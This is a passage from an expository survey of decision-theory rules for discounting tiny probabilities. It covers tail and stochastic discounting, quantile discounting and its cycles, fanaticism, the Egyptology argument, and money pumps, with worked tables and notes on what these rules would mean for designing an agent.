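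Barrington's other objections are about what an agent fails to take into account when it ignores a state. In one example, a surgeon has to choose between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. Each has a 0.499 chance of curing her, depending on her genes, and there is a 0.002 chance of a malfunction that will paralyse her. If it malfunctions, the second implant will still cure her depression, but the first won't. A surgeon who ignores the possibility of a malfunction regards the two implants as equally good.

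Some discounters would add a principle that an agent should never choose a dominated option, but that doesn't help here. Neither implant dominates the other, because each is better for one of the two sets of genes the patient might have. Using expected utility as a tie-breaker does help, provided that paralysis is not infinitely bad. But a small change in the probabilities would remove the tie. If the first implant suited her genes with a probability of 0.4995 and the second with a probability of 0.4985, the surgeon would choose the first, even though the second would have a slightly higher overall chance of curing her.

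Barrington also imagines a car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear warheads if the car hits anyone. The chance of hitting someone on the way to work is presumably small enough to ignore, so a commuter who ignores it would be as willing to drive this car as a normal one. A tie-breaker would make the commuter prefer the normal car, but the commuter would still choose the rigged car if it were a minute faster.

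An agent may also want to ignore a state for one purpose but not for another. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is home, and he is home one night in 365. With a cutoff of 1/350, you can ignore that chance and play. A billionaire friend then offers you a bet that pays you $1 billion if your housemate is home and loses you a cent if he isn't. The bet is worth about $2.7 million, but you turn it down because you have treated the chance that he is home as zero.

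One reply is to use a different cutoff for each act, high for playing the trumpet and low for betting. Barrington answers with an act that combines the two. The friend offers you a gold trumpet or a silver one, and playing the gold one also means accepting the bet. If you ignore the chance that your housemate is home, the bet looks like a sure loss of one cent. If you count that chance, your absolute duty forbids playing either trumpet, because you might break your promise. With either cutoff, you pass up a very good bet.

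This last step depends on the duty being absolute. If breaking the promise were only finitely bad, you could give the chance of breaking it full weight and still find the bet easily worth taking. But then you would be maximizing expected utility, and you wouldn't need the cutoff.

### Who has to do the ignoring

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is that how small a risk must be to count as negligible depends on how many people it affects. If each of 100 people has a one-in-10,000 lifetime risk of death, that risk might seem small enough to ignore. In a population of 10^20, a lifetime risk of 10^-12 would kill about 100 million people, though the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody doubted that a risk that small was negligible. So a cutoff has to vary with the context, and someone must decide how large a context to consider.

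For example, suppose a one-in-10,000 risk of death counts as negligible if it affects no more than 100 people. A new chemical imposes this risk on a country of a million, so it will kill about 100 of them. The national government can't ignore that risk. But if 10,000 villages of 100 people decide separately, every village can ignore it, and together they accept the same 100 deaths.

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision should cover the whole population. But a regulator would then have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that people will introduce later, which no ordinary decision-maker can do. This requirement also undermines one of the main practical arguments for a cutoff, that ignoring small risks makes decisions easier.

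Risk analysts have defended the principle. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, note that analysts commonly use it and that most of the dispute has relied on frameworks that describe risk by probability alone. They also consider approaches that focus on uncertainty, such as ignoring a small probability only when the knowledge behind it is strong. Lundgren and Stefánsson had argued in their original article that this makes no difference, because the same problems arise at every level of uncertainty for which someone sets a cutoff. They clarified the argument in a reply to Aven and Seif, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

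Requiring strong knowledge would prevent some bad decisions, particularly when the estimate is little more than a guess. But it doesn't help the villages, since they could know the chemical's risk exactly and still ignore it.

### Removing dominated options first

Discounters can also supplement their rule with a dominance principle, as Monton suggested. Kosonen describes a full version in which the agent first removes every option that another option statewise or stochastically dominates, then applies some form of discounting to the rest, so it never chooses a dominated option. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, but accepts that some people may think the better fit with intuition is worth the extra complexity.

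The filter has no effect on the cycle with the random number, because none of its three options dominates another. It can also create a new cycle. In the four-state example, B dominates A, but lexical discounting values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00. Suppose a third option pays $5.02 for certain. The agent then prefers B to A because of the filter, but prefers A to the third option and the third option to B because of their values.

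The agent's choice again depends on which options are available. If it can choose only between A and the sure payment, it chooses A. If B is also available, the filter removes A, and the agent takes the sure payment. The same $5.02 produces the same cycle in the two-coin case.

A small change in payoffs can also make the filter ineffective. If A paid one cent in state 4 instead of nothing, B would no longer dominate it, and the agent would again choose A, valuing it about five and a half cents above B. Only half a cent of that difference would come from the extra payment. The rest would come from the same rescaling that previously led the agent to choose a dominated option.

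*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) more radically treats stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice under risk. An agent that cares about the total value of the world is uncertain about much of that value whatever it does, and this background uncertainty affects which options dominate others. The resulting theory strictly limits choices involving modest payoffs at middling probabilities, but leaves much more freedom over tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. An agent may therefore ignore some long shots, but which ones depends on how much is at stake in the likelier outcomes and how wide the background uncertainty is, so the theory gives designers no general cutoff.

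The table lists the variants and the principles they break.

| Variant | What the agent ignores | Principle it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Unlikely outcomes | Statewise dominance | The free chance of $1,000,000 |
| Lexical discounting | Unlikely outcomes, except in a tie | Statewise dominance | $10 becomes $100 in state 2 |
| Pairwise state discounting | Unlikely states, grouped for each pair of options | Acyclicity on a single menu; stochastic dominance | A, B and C; the two coins |
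| Set-dependent state discounting | Unlikely states, grouped for the whole menu | Acyclicity across menus; contraction and expansion consistency; stochastic dominance | Adding C to A and B; the two coins |
| State discounting with a fixed list | Unlikely states on one list made in advance | Stochastic dominance | The two coins |
| Baseline state discounting | Unlikely states, grouped by comparing each option with doing nothing | Statewise dominance | $10 becomes $100 on number 50 |
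| Lexical discounting after removing dominated options | Unlikely outcomes, except in a tie | Acyclicity | A, B and a sure $5.02 |

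## Discarding the best and worst tails

Most of these failures arise because the agent ignores an outcome or state for being unlikely, regardless of how it ranks. An agent can instead rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and discard or limit only the extremes. Tail discounting and stochastic discounting both work this way, and Kosonen considers them more plausible than the other versions.

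### Trimming and clipping

Both rules are easiest to write with a quantile function, Q. For any share s between 0 and 1, Q(s) is the utility below which a share s of the option's probability lies. Q(0.5) is the median, for example, and the agent has at most a 1% chance of doing better than Q(0.99). Expected utility is the area under the whole curve:

EU = ∫₀¹ Q(s) ds

In tail discounting, the agent trims a share t from each end and averages the rest:

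Trimmed value = [∫ Q(s) ds from t to 1 − t] / (1 − 2t)

The agent can also clip the extremes instead of removing them. It then counts everything in the bottom share t as Q(t) and everything in the top share as Q(1 − t):

Clipped value = [∫ Q(s) ds from t to 1 − t] + t × Q(t) + t × Q(1 − t)

If Q jumps exactly at 1 − t, the agent uses the higher value there, so that a chance of exactly t still counts.

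The two rules differ most just above the cutoff. Suppose t is 1/10,000 and a ticket has a 2/10,000 chance of a prize worth a million utils. Its clipped value is 200 utils, the same as its expected utility, but its trimmed value is about 100, because trimming removes half of the chance. If the chance falls to 1/10,000, the clipped value is 100 utils and the trimmed value is zero. If it falls any further, the clipped value jumps from 100 to zero, which is the kind of jump that the Continuity Money Pump exploits. The trimmed value has no such jump, but trimming makes the agent underrate every risk that is only a little above the cutoff.

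### The $10 and $100 prizes again

Trimming and clipping both give the right answer in the case that lexical discounting gets wrong. Option A has a 0.50 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100, while option B has a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100. Both options otherwise pay nothing, and the cutoff is 0.03.

For both options, Q is 0 up to 0.49 and 10 from there to at least 0.97. The integral from 0.03 to 0.97 is therefore (0.97 − 0.49) × 10 = 4.8 for each, and

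Trimmed value = 4.8 / 0.94 ≈ 5.1

Clipped value = 4.8 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.03 × 10 = 5.1

The options tie under either rule, so the agent compares their ordinary expected values, $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B, and chooses B.

The tie depends on trimming exactly 0.03 of probability from the top. For A, the agent removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10. For B, it removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10. If it dropped only outcomes that lay entirely in the tail, it would keep each option's full chance of $10. It would then value A at $5.05 and B at $5.00 and make the same mistake as before.

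### Why the ranking is well behaved

The rule scores each option using that option's quantile function and breaks ties by expected utility. Neither the score nor the expected utility depends on which other options are available, so the ranking is transitive.

Q also depends only on how likely each level of utility is. Dividing an outcome into a thousand equally good versions doesn't change Q, and making those versions slightly different changes Q only slightly. Naive discounting gave opposite answers for Boris's and Doris's nearly identical missiles. With the same cutoff and each death counted as −1, their clipped values are −0.400 and −0.396. In Pruss's game with 100,000 equally likely prizes and a cutoff of 1/10,000, the agent trims the ten lowest and ten highest prizes and averages the rest, getting almost $50,000.

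The rules respect stochastic dominance. If one option dominates another, its Q is at least as high at every s, so its trimmed and clipped values are at least as high too. These values can be equal if the whole advantage lies in the tails, but the tie-breaker uses the area under the entire curve, so it ranks the dominant option higher.

Breaking ties by expected utility fails when it is infinite or undefined. Suppose a version of the St Petersburg game pays one extra coin whenever the first head comes after the 20th toss. With a cutoff of 1/10,000, the improvement lies entirely in the discarded tail, so both games have the same score. Both also have infinite expected utility, so the tie remains. A designer could have the agent check for dominance in such cases, though this wouldn't break every tie.

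Beckstead and Thomas point out that tail discounting is an extreme form of risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to describe attitudes to risk. In that theory, the agent passes probabilities through a risk function r and weights each outcome by

r(chance of that outcome or better) − r(chance of something better)

If the risk function r in Buchak's theory is 0 up to t, rises linearly to 1 at 1 − t and stays there, the theory gives the trimmed value. Defenders of tail discounting can therefore adapt some of the arguments for her theory.

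Discarding the best and worst tails requires an agent to rank all outcomes on a single scale. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that quantiles are hard to define when some outcomes can't be ranked against each other, even as equally good. An agent that weighs several values without a fixed exchange rate may therefore have no worst-to-best order from which to discard the tails.

### Gains and losses from zero

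Kosonen's stochastic discounting differs slightly from the two-sided clipping above, because it treats gains and losses separately. The agent limits gains to the highest level it has at least probability t of reaching, limits losses in the same way, and adds the two results. In terms of Q, it restricts every outcome to the range from

min(0, Q(t)) to max(0, Q(1 − t))

It therefore moves extreme values only towards zero. When an option's chances of a gain and of a loss are both large enough, the result is the same as two-sided clipping.

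The difference matters when every outcome is on the same side of zero. In one of Kosonen's examples, the probability cutoff is 0.02. Option A has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10, and option B pays $1 for certain. An agent with no money ignores the possible loss, values A at $9.90 and chooses it. An agent that already has $2,000 and applies the rule to its total wealth would still have $1,000 after the loss. Because that is above zero, the agent counts the outcome in full, values A at just under $2,000 and chooses B, which is worth $2,001. With two-sided clipping, both agents would choose A.

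Kosonen calls the version that uses total value "absolutist stochastic discounting". It needs an objective zero point, and it makes choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant. For example, if an altruistic agent includes past value in its total, learning that the past was better than it thought could move its outcomes above zero and stop it from ignoring a tiny chance of a large loss.

### Chances of a vast good from elsewhere

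Trimming and clipping don't need a zero point, but they still let irrelevant facts affect the agent's decisions. Both depend on its whole distribution of outcomes, including outcomes that have nothing to do with the choice.

Suppose Pascal has a cutoff of 1/10,000 when he meets Bostrom's mugger. If he has no other prospects, he clips away the promised 10^18 happy days and keeps his wallet. Now suppose he also thinks he has a 1/1,000 chance of 10^18 happy days in an afterlife, whether or not he pays the mugger. Q(1 − t) is then about 10^18 instead of roughly zero, so he no longer clips away a reward of that size. Paying raises his chance of getting at least that much by almost 10^-16, which is worth about 100 utils, so he gives up the wallet, as an ordinary expected utility maximizer would.

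He still has some protection, because he would treat a promise of 10^30 days as a promise of only about 10^18 days. In effect, the afterlife limits what the mugger can offer. But that limit is very high, and Kosonen notes that an agent with a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven would rarely discount small probabilities at all.

The same feature can also be an advantage. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's work on the far future, an agent that uses tail discounting doesn't ignore human extinction, even if it is improbable. Worlds better and worse than extinction are both likely enough that extinction lies in the middle of the distribution.

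Beckstead and Thomas describe a more disturbing kind of dependence, which affects any theory that rules out accepting a slightly lower probability in exchange for a much larger prize. Suppose the cutoff is 1/10,000, and 1,000 people in a distant galaxy may receive some benefit regardless of what the agent does. The agent can give the same benefit to a billion more people or to another 1,000, with the probabilities shown here.

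| | State 1 (0.000099) | State 2 (0.000002) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefited anyway | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the agent chooses A | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the agent chooses B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A benefits an extra billion people in state 1, while B benefits an extra 1,000 in the much less likely state 2. The expected number of extra people is 99,000 for A and 0.002 for B. But A's total chance of benefiting anyone is 0.000099, below the cutoff, and B's is 0.000101, above it, so the agent chooses B whether it trims or clips. If the distant people did not exist, both options would score zero and the tie-breaker would favour A.

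### Measuring from a baseline

Kosonen's baseline versions avoid this dependence. For each state, the agent works out how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing, then trims or clips those differences. Pascal's afterlife is the same whether or not he pays, so it drops out of the comparison. He almost certainly loses 1 util by paying, and the tiny chance of a vast gain is again negligible.

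The drawback is that the agent can violate stochastic dominance. For example, suppose doing nothing pays a random whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Another option pays $101 if that number is 1, and otherwise pays $1 less than doing nothing. Its possible prizes are $1 to $99 and $101, all equally likely, so it is better than doing nothing, whose prizes are $1 to $100. But compared with doing nothing, it gains $100 with probability 0.01 and loses $1 with probability 0.99. With a cutoff of 0.03, the agent ignores the gain and refuses the better option.

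Adjusting the baseline cannot remove the problem entirely. Kosonen cites a result by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who showed that any theory that rejects fanaticism must either let unaffected parts of the world influence its rankings or violate stochastic dominance.

### Cibinel's dilemma

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible, as in Pruss's game. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for telling which of them matter. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts or to cyclic preferences.

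Tail discounting is such a procedure, and its ranking is transitive, so it must have the first problem. It discards small probabilities at the ends of the distribution but gives full weight to small changes in the middle. Tarsney illustrates the difference with two choices. The first, with numbers filled in, is between one unit of value for certain and a 2 × 10^-15 chance of 10^15 units. The gamble has an expected value of two units, but a tail discounter ignores it and takes the sure unit.

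In the other choice, the large good already has a probability of almost exactly one half. The agent can add one unit to every outcome or raise the probability of the large good by 2 × 10^-15. Now the tail discounter gives up the sure unit for the increase in probability, which is worth 2/(1 − 2t) to it. This is slightly more than the two units it would be worth to an expected value maximizer, because the tail discounter rescales the probabilities that remain after trimming.

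Tarsney thinks anyone who finds the gamble unreasonable in the first choice will also find it unreasonable in the second, and that nearly all practical cases resemble the second. A voter's candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning, which one vote changes very slightly. Someone trying to prevent human extinction also changes a risk that is neither close to zero nor close to one. If that risk is 50%, a tail discounter will sacrifice as much as an expected value maximizer to reduce it by a tiny amount.

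### Quantile discounting and its cycles

To avoid this, the agent would have to ignore small changes in probability wherever they occur. Tarsney describes a rule that does so, called quantile discounting. The agent compares two options by drawing their quantile functions on the same graph. It prefers X to Y if

- Y's curve is higher than X's over a total width of no more than t, and
- X's curve is higher than Y's over a total width of at least some second threshold, which can't exceed 1 − t.

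The size of the gap between the curves makes no difference. In Tarsney's second choice, the sure unit has the higher curve everywhere except over a width of 2 × 10^-15, so the agent takes it. Pascal also keeps his wallet, with or without the afterlife. Under this test, the agent never prefers a stochastically dominated option, because such an option's curve is never higher. Tarsney leaves open how to combine the test with expected value for choices it doesn't settle.

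But quantile discounting produces cycles. The following version of Tarsney's example has four equally likely states, an unrealistically high cutoff of 0.25, and a second threshold of 0.75. The trimmed values are for a tail discounter with the same cutoff.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Expected utility | Trimmed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
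| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.50 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 3.0 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

From B onwards, each option's curve is above the previous option's over three quarters of the range and below it over the remaining quarter. The quantile discounter therefore prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But it also prefers A to E, because A gives 5 for certain and E gives 4 for certain.

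An expected utility maximizer would keep A. A tail discounter would trade A for B and then stop. It refuses C because switching would lower the payoff in state 2 from 6 to 2, and that loss falls in the middle of the distribution, which the agent weights fully.

The example also suggests why, as Cibinel argues, letting the cutoff vary with context doesn't escape the dilemma. The agent could break the cycle by lowering its cutoff for one of the comparisons and refusing that exchange. But it would then give up an improvement in three states to avoid a loss in the fourth. With a realistic cutoff there would be thousands or millions of states, and refusing would mean giving up an almost certain improvement because of a tiny probability of loss. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework that justifies discounting, one must either accept the unwelcome consequences of fanaticism or question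 whether a normative theory of decisions is viable.

Tarsney proves that rules other than quantile discounting also lead to cycles. An agent's preferences must be cyclic if every outcome could be better, the agent prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one, and it always prefers some sufficiently large improvement to every sufficiently small shift in probability. But an agent that ignores differences below 10^-15 may have no cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, which would make it hard to exploit. Tarsney still regards cyclic preferences as a serious drawback.

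Tarsney suggests that an agent could behave much like a quantile discounter without sharing all of its preferences. The agent could start with only one preference among the five options, for A over E, and treat each exchange as settling another. After moving from A to B, then C, then D, it would be committed to regarding D as at least as good as A. It would therefore refuse E, which it already considers worse than A. This prevents the sure loss, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its history. A copy that started with D could still accept E.

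Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, an agent may refuse some long shots, but it can't always ignore small changes in probability.

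## Costs shared by every rule that refuses extreme long shots

Some of the faults described so far belong only to particular cutoffs. Bounded utility avoids one of them, because it never makes a gamble worthless just because someone has divided one of its outcomes into two. But every rule that isn't fanatical has drawbacks, whether or not it contains a cutoff.

### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

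| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.50 |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks good on its own, but someone who accepts them all exchanges a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. A theory can recommend the whole series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and others call fanaticism. It can reject one of the trades however many years the devil adds, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or it can give up transitivity by ranking each ticket above the one before but not the last above the first.

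The exact numbers don't matter. A theory that avoids timidity must hold that a large enough prize always makes up for cutting the chance of winning by some fixed percentage, perhaps a millionth of one percent. Enough of these cuts will bring the chance below any level above zero.

An agent that uses naive discounting with Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000 accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next, whatever the prize. By then it has given up a guaranteed year for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of more years. An agent with bounded utility also stops trading at some point, because additional years eventually add almost nothing to its utility.

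Refusing can look worse when the losses are small. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 instead, but in 1% of the cases where it works, it will save only 999. A further modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Suppose an agent won't trade the original machine for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. If its preferences are transitive, it must object to at least one modification, even though each saves one fewer person in an unlikely case and ten times as many people in the other cases where the machine works.

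Accepting every trade causes problems too. Given any prize for certain, a fanatical agent would prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger prize. It would then prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger prize to that second prize for certain, and so on. The agent would consider a game that offers all these larger prizes at those chances better than any prize it could win, so it would always want to exchange its winnings for another game. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a fanatical agent prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain.

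### Tarsney's proof that the preferences are cyclic

Tarsney proves that an agent's preferences must form a circle if it refuses long shots thoroughly enough, which makes giving up transitivity harder to accept. The four conflicting premises are general anti-fanaticism (the agent always prefers some sure improvement to any shift in probability of p or less), no best outcome (every outcome could be better), minimal dominance (the agent prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one) and acyclicity (the agent's preferences never form a circle).

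The cycle of five options in the previous section is a small case of the proof. In general, the agent chooses a whole number n large enough that 1/n is no more than p, and considers n equally likely states. It starts with n + 1 improvements in every state. Each exchange adds one improvement in every state but removes n + 1 from a single state, a different one each time. The agent accepts because it gains a guaranteed improvement and loses only a 1/n chance of something much better. After n exchanges, every state has gained n improvements and lost n + 1. The agent is now certain to be worse off than at the start, so it prefers its original position, and its preferences form a cycle.

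Leibniz would have denied that every outcome could be better, since he thought the actual world was the best possible. Cramer's way of valuing money violates minimal dominance because it counts all sufficiently large prizes as equal. Tarsney finds rejecting either premise unattractive and considers acyclicity the most controversial premise. A parallel proof for harms assumes that every outcome could be worse.

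Tail discounting and ordinary bounded utility both reject Pascal's mugger, but they avoid the proof because they violate its first premise when probabilities are intermediate. The proof also doesn't establish fanaticism. If Tarsney replaces acyclicity with completeness and transitivity, it follows only that an agent must sometimes prefer a tiny shift in probability to a certain improvement, as an agent with bounded utility already does.

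### Should ancient Egypt matter?

The Egyptology argument is named after an objection to judging the world by its average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a similar argument against every theory that rejects fanaticism. This argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options should not change which is better.

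*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives a small example, with an unrealistically high probability to keep the table short. The five states are equally likely, and each entry is a number of happy lives.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaffected background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
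| Long shot plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, both options have the same chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. In the remaining case, the long shot gives 1,000 lives and the safe option gives 5, so the long shot is better by stochastic dominance. An agent that prefers the safe option without the background must either change its preference because of lives it can't affect or violate stochastic dominance. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance if it uses a million states.

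Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) raises the objection that separability and stochastic dominance conflict even for fanatics. The objection adapts a result that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved and Goodsell applied to population ethics. In Wilkinson's version, a coin decides whether a St Petersburg game takes place. The heads game pays only if the coin lands heads, and the tails game only if tails, so the two are equally good. Now suppose the heads game is also part of the unaffected background.

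| Total payment | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads game plus background | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Tails game plus background | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

Only the background has changed, but the tails game is now better by stochastic dominance. Russell concludes that we should trust intuitions about separability less, including in the cases that seem to support fanaticism.

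Wilkinson replies by applying separability only when the background is probabilistically independent of both options. This restriction avoids the contradiction, because the heads game is not independent of itself. It also blocks the argument based on Barrett's table, because the same states determine the background and the long shot there. But Wilkinson can still reach that argument's conclusion by using a theorem of Tarsney's about wide, independent uncertainty.

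For example, suppose the safe option saves one life and the long shot has a 1/1,000 chance of saving a million. The agent is also unsure about the total value of what happened in ancient Egypt. Its uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly fat tails, with a scale of 2,000 lives. Consider the total that Egypt's value has an even chance of reaching by itself. The safe option raises that chance by about 1 in 4,000, because one extra life rarely makes the difference. The long shot raises it by about 1 in 2,000, because it succeeds once in 1,000 times and Egypt's value would have fallen short in half of those cases. The long shot also does better at every other total, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. Wilkinson argues that if Egypt is irrelevant to the choice, the long shot must be better without it too. With wide enough background uncertainty,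 the same result holds for any probability above zero.

Wilkinson still has to justify the restricted principle without also justifying the general one, under which an agent should already prefer whatever it would prefer no matter which answer it learned. Wilkinson's reason is that whatever the agent learned about Egypt, it would face the same two options, with every outcome shifted by the same amount. Russell had shown that the general principle rules out fanaticism. A fanatical agent about to play one St Petersburg game would prefer a second, independent game to any prize the first could pay, even if the first game had slightly better prizes. The restricted principle doesn't apply there, because learning the prize does more than shift both options equally.

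### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett argues that these costs don't favour fanaticism, because fanatics face similar or worse ones. The reply to the devil's trades is that the boundary between significant and negligible chances is vague. No single 0.1% reduction seems to make a significant chance negligible, just as losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, but 50,000 reductions together still could. A vague boundary also explains why the early trades look good and the final ticket looks terrible, whereas a fanatic has to dismiss the reaction to the final ticket.

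Barrett's reply about Egypt is that fanatics must either give up stochastic dominance or restrict separability. If they restrict separability, remote events can still affect their decisions. For example, some uncertain fact about physics or human nature might influence both how well the Egyptians lived and how well a present policy will work. The two would then be correlated, so Wilkinson's restricted principle would not apply.

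Fanatics and moderates can both remove Egypt from the comparison by evaluating only the difference each option makes. Barrett favours the baseline version of tail discounting, which can violate ordinary stochastic dominance but respects stochastic dominance between the differences. Neither side can keep every attractive principle, and Barrett sees no reason to choose fanaticism, which also has to value a game above every prize it can yield.

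This is a good defence of moderation as a theory but less useful to a designer, because a program can't leave its boundary vague. The contradictions for moderates can also arise with just five possible outcomes, whereas those for fanatics require infinitely many. An expected value maximizer that considers only finitely many outcomes satisfies transitivity, separability and stochastic dominance together. Barrett answers that an agent can't be certain that no ancient Egyptian ever played a St Petersburg game. That is true, but many programs will never represent the possibility.

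### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney's theory in *Exceeding Expectations* requires only that an agent avoid stochastically dominated options. Unlike Wilkinson, Tarsney includes the background when comparing options. According to *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, Tarsney considers Pascal's wagers misleading because they leave the background out. Without any background, neither saving one life for certain nor a 1/1,000 chance of saving a million dominates the other, so an agent may choose either. With the Laplace background, it must choose the long shot.

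With the same background, that requirement no longer applies if the chance of success is below about 1 in 2,000. No prize can then make the long shot dominant, because the safe option does more to avoid the very lowest totals. This limit depends on the stakes. If the safe option saves 1,000 lives instead of one, the agent may refuse any chance below about 39%. If only one life is at stake and the scale of the background is two billion lives, the limit falls to about one in two billion. So the theory often agrees with expected value when the stakes are modest compared with the background.

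The limit also depends on the shape of the tails. If the background followed a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the long shot would never dominate, however wide the distribution. A designer would therefore have to know how likely the most extreme background values are, and the evidence is likely to be weakest for those values.

Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because the theory doesn't rank refusing an extreme wager above accepting it. The theory permits an agent that meets Pascal's mugger either to keep its wallet or to hand it over, so a designer would need another rule to decide which it does.

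The intermediate view that Tarsney defends in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* leaves less freedom in practice than it might seem to, because any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank real options by expected value. This sometimes means giving great weight to small probabilities.

### Which costs would affect an agent's behaviour

A tester could observe timidity directly by offering an agent the devil's trades and noting where it stopped accepting them. Cycles would be harder to find. If an agent ignored differences in probability of up to 1/10,000, Tarsney's construction would take 10,000 exchanges, which an agent making a million decisions a day could complete in about a quarter of an hour. With Monton's cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent working at the same rate would need more than five million years.

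Dependence on remote facts could matter sooner. If an agent's goals cover the whole world, news about events it can't affect could reverse its decision, and someone could exploit this by feeding it false information. Far fewer such events matter to the goals of an agent that only minimizes one warehouse's costs. Evaluating only the difference each option makes removes the dependence, but engineers might then find violations of stochastic dominance in the agent's records.

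The contradictions involving St Petersburg games are mainly objections to a theory of what is better, since no test could offer infinitely many prizes of unlimited size. Vagueness and options that a theory can't rank are also mainly objections to such a theory, since a program has to choose anyway.

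## Sequences of choices and money pumps

Trimming and clipping respect stochastic dominance in any single choice, but an agent usually makes several choices, often with chance events between them. Every version of probability discounting has trouble with such sequences because it violates independence.

### How mixing hides a serious risk

Kosonen illustrates the violation with an agent that uses stochastic discounting and a cutoff of 0.02. It considers three prospects:

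- A pays nothing, for certain.
- B has an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C pays $1, for certain.

The agent prefers A to B, as almost anyone would. Suppose it has a 98% chance of getting C whatever it chooses, and a 2% chance of getting its choice of A or B.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance | Expected value | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed with C | $0 | $0 | $1 | $0.98 | $0.98 |
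| B mixed with C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | −$9,999.01 | $0.99 |

The loss now has a probability of only 0.01, so the agent ignores it and prefers the mixture with B. It would do the same if the loss were a trillion dollars.

Tail discounting gives the same result with a cutoff of 0.01, valuing the mixtures at about $0.99 and $1.00. State discounting with a cutoff of 0.02 avoids the problem in this case, because it ignores both 1% states and then breaks the tie correctly. But it fails if B has a 40% chance of the loss and the choice matters 4% of the time. The agent then ignores the state with the loss (probability 0.016) but counts the state where B gains $1 (probability 0.024).

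### The Independence Money Pump

A seller can exploit this preference. Kosonen takes the structure of the scheme from Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. The agent starts with B mixed with C and knows in advance everything that could happen:

1. The seller offers to take half a cent and let the agent keep its mixture, with no further offers.
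2. If the agent refuses, a random draw gives it C with a probability of 98% and B with a probability of 2%.
3. If it gets B, the seller offers to exchange B for A at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards. At step 3 it would accept, since getting nothing is better than an even chance of losing a million dollars. Refusing at step 1 therefore amounts to choosing A mixed with C, which it values at 98 cents. Paying gives it B mixed with C, minus half a cent, which it values at about 98.5 cents, so it pays.

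But the agent could have kept its original mixture for free by refusing both offers, and it would have been half a cent richer however the draw and the gamble turned out. It also paid to lose a free way out of the gamble. An expected utility maximizer would refuse the first offer and accept the second.

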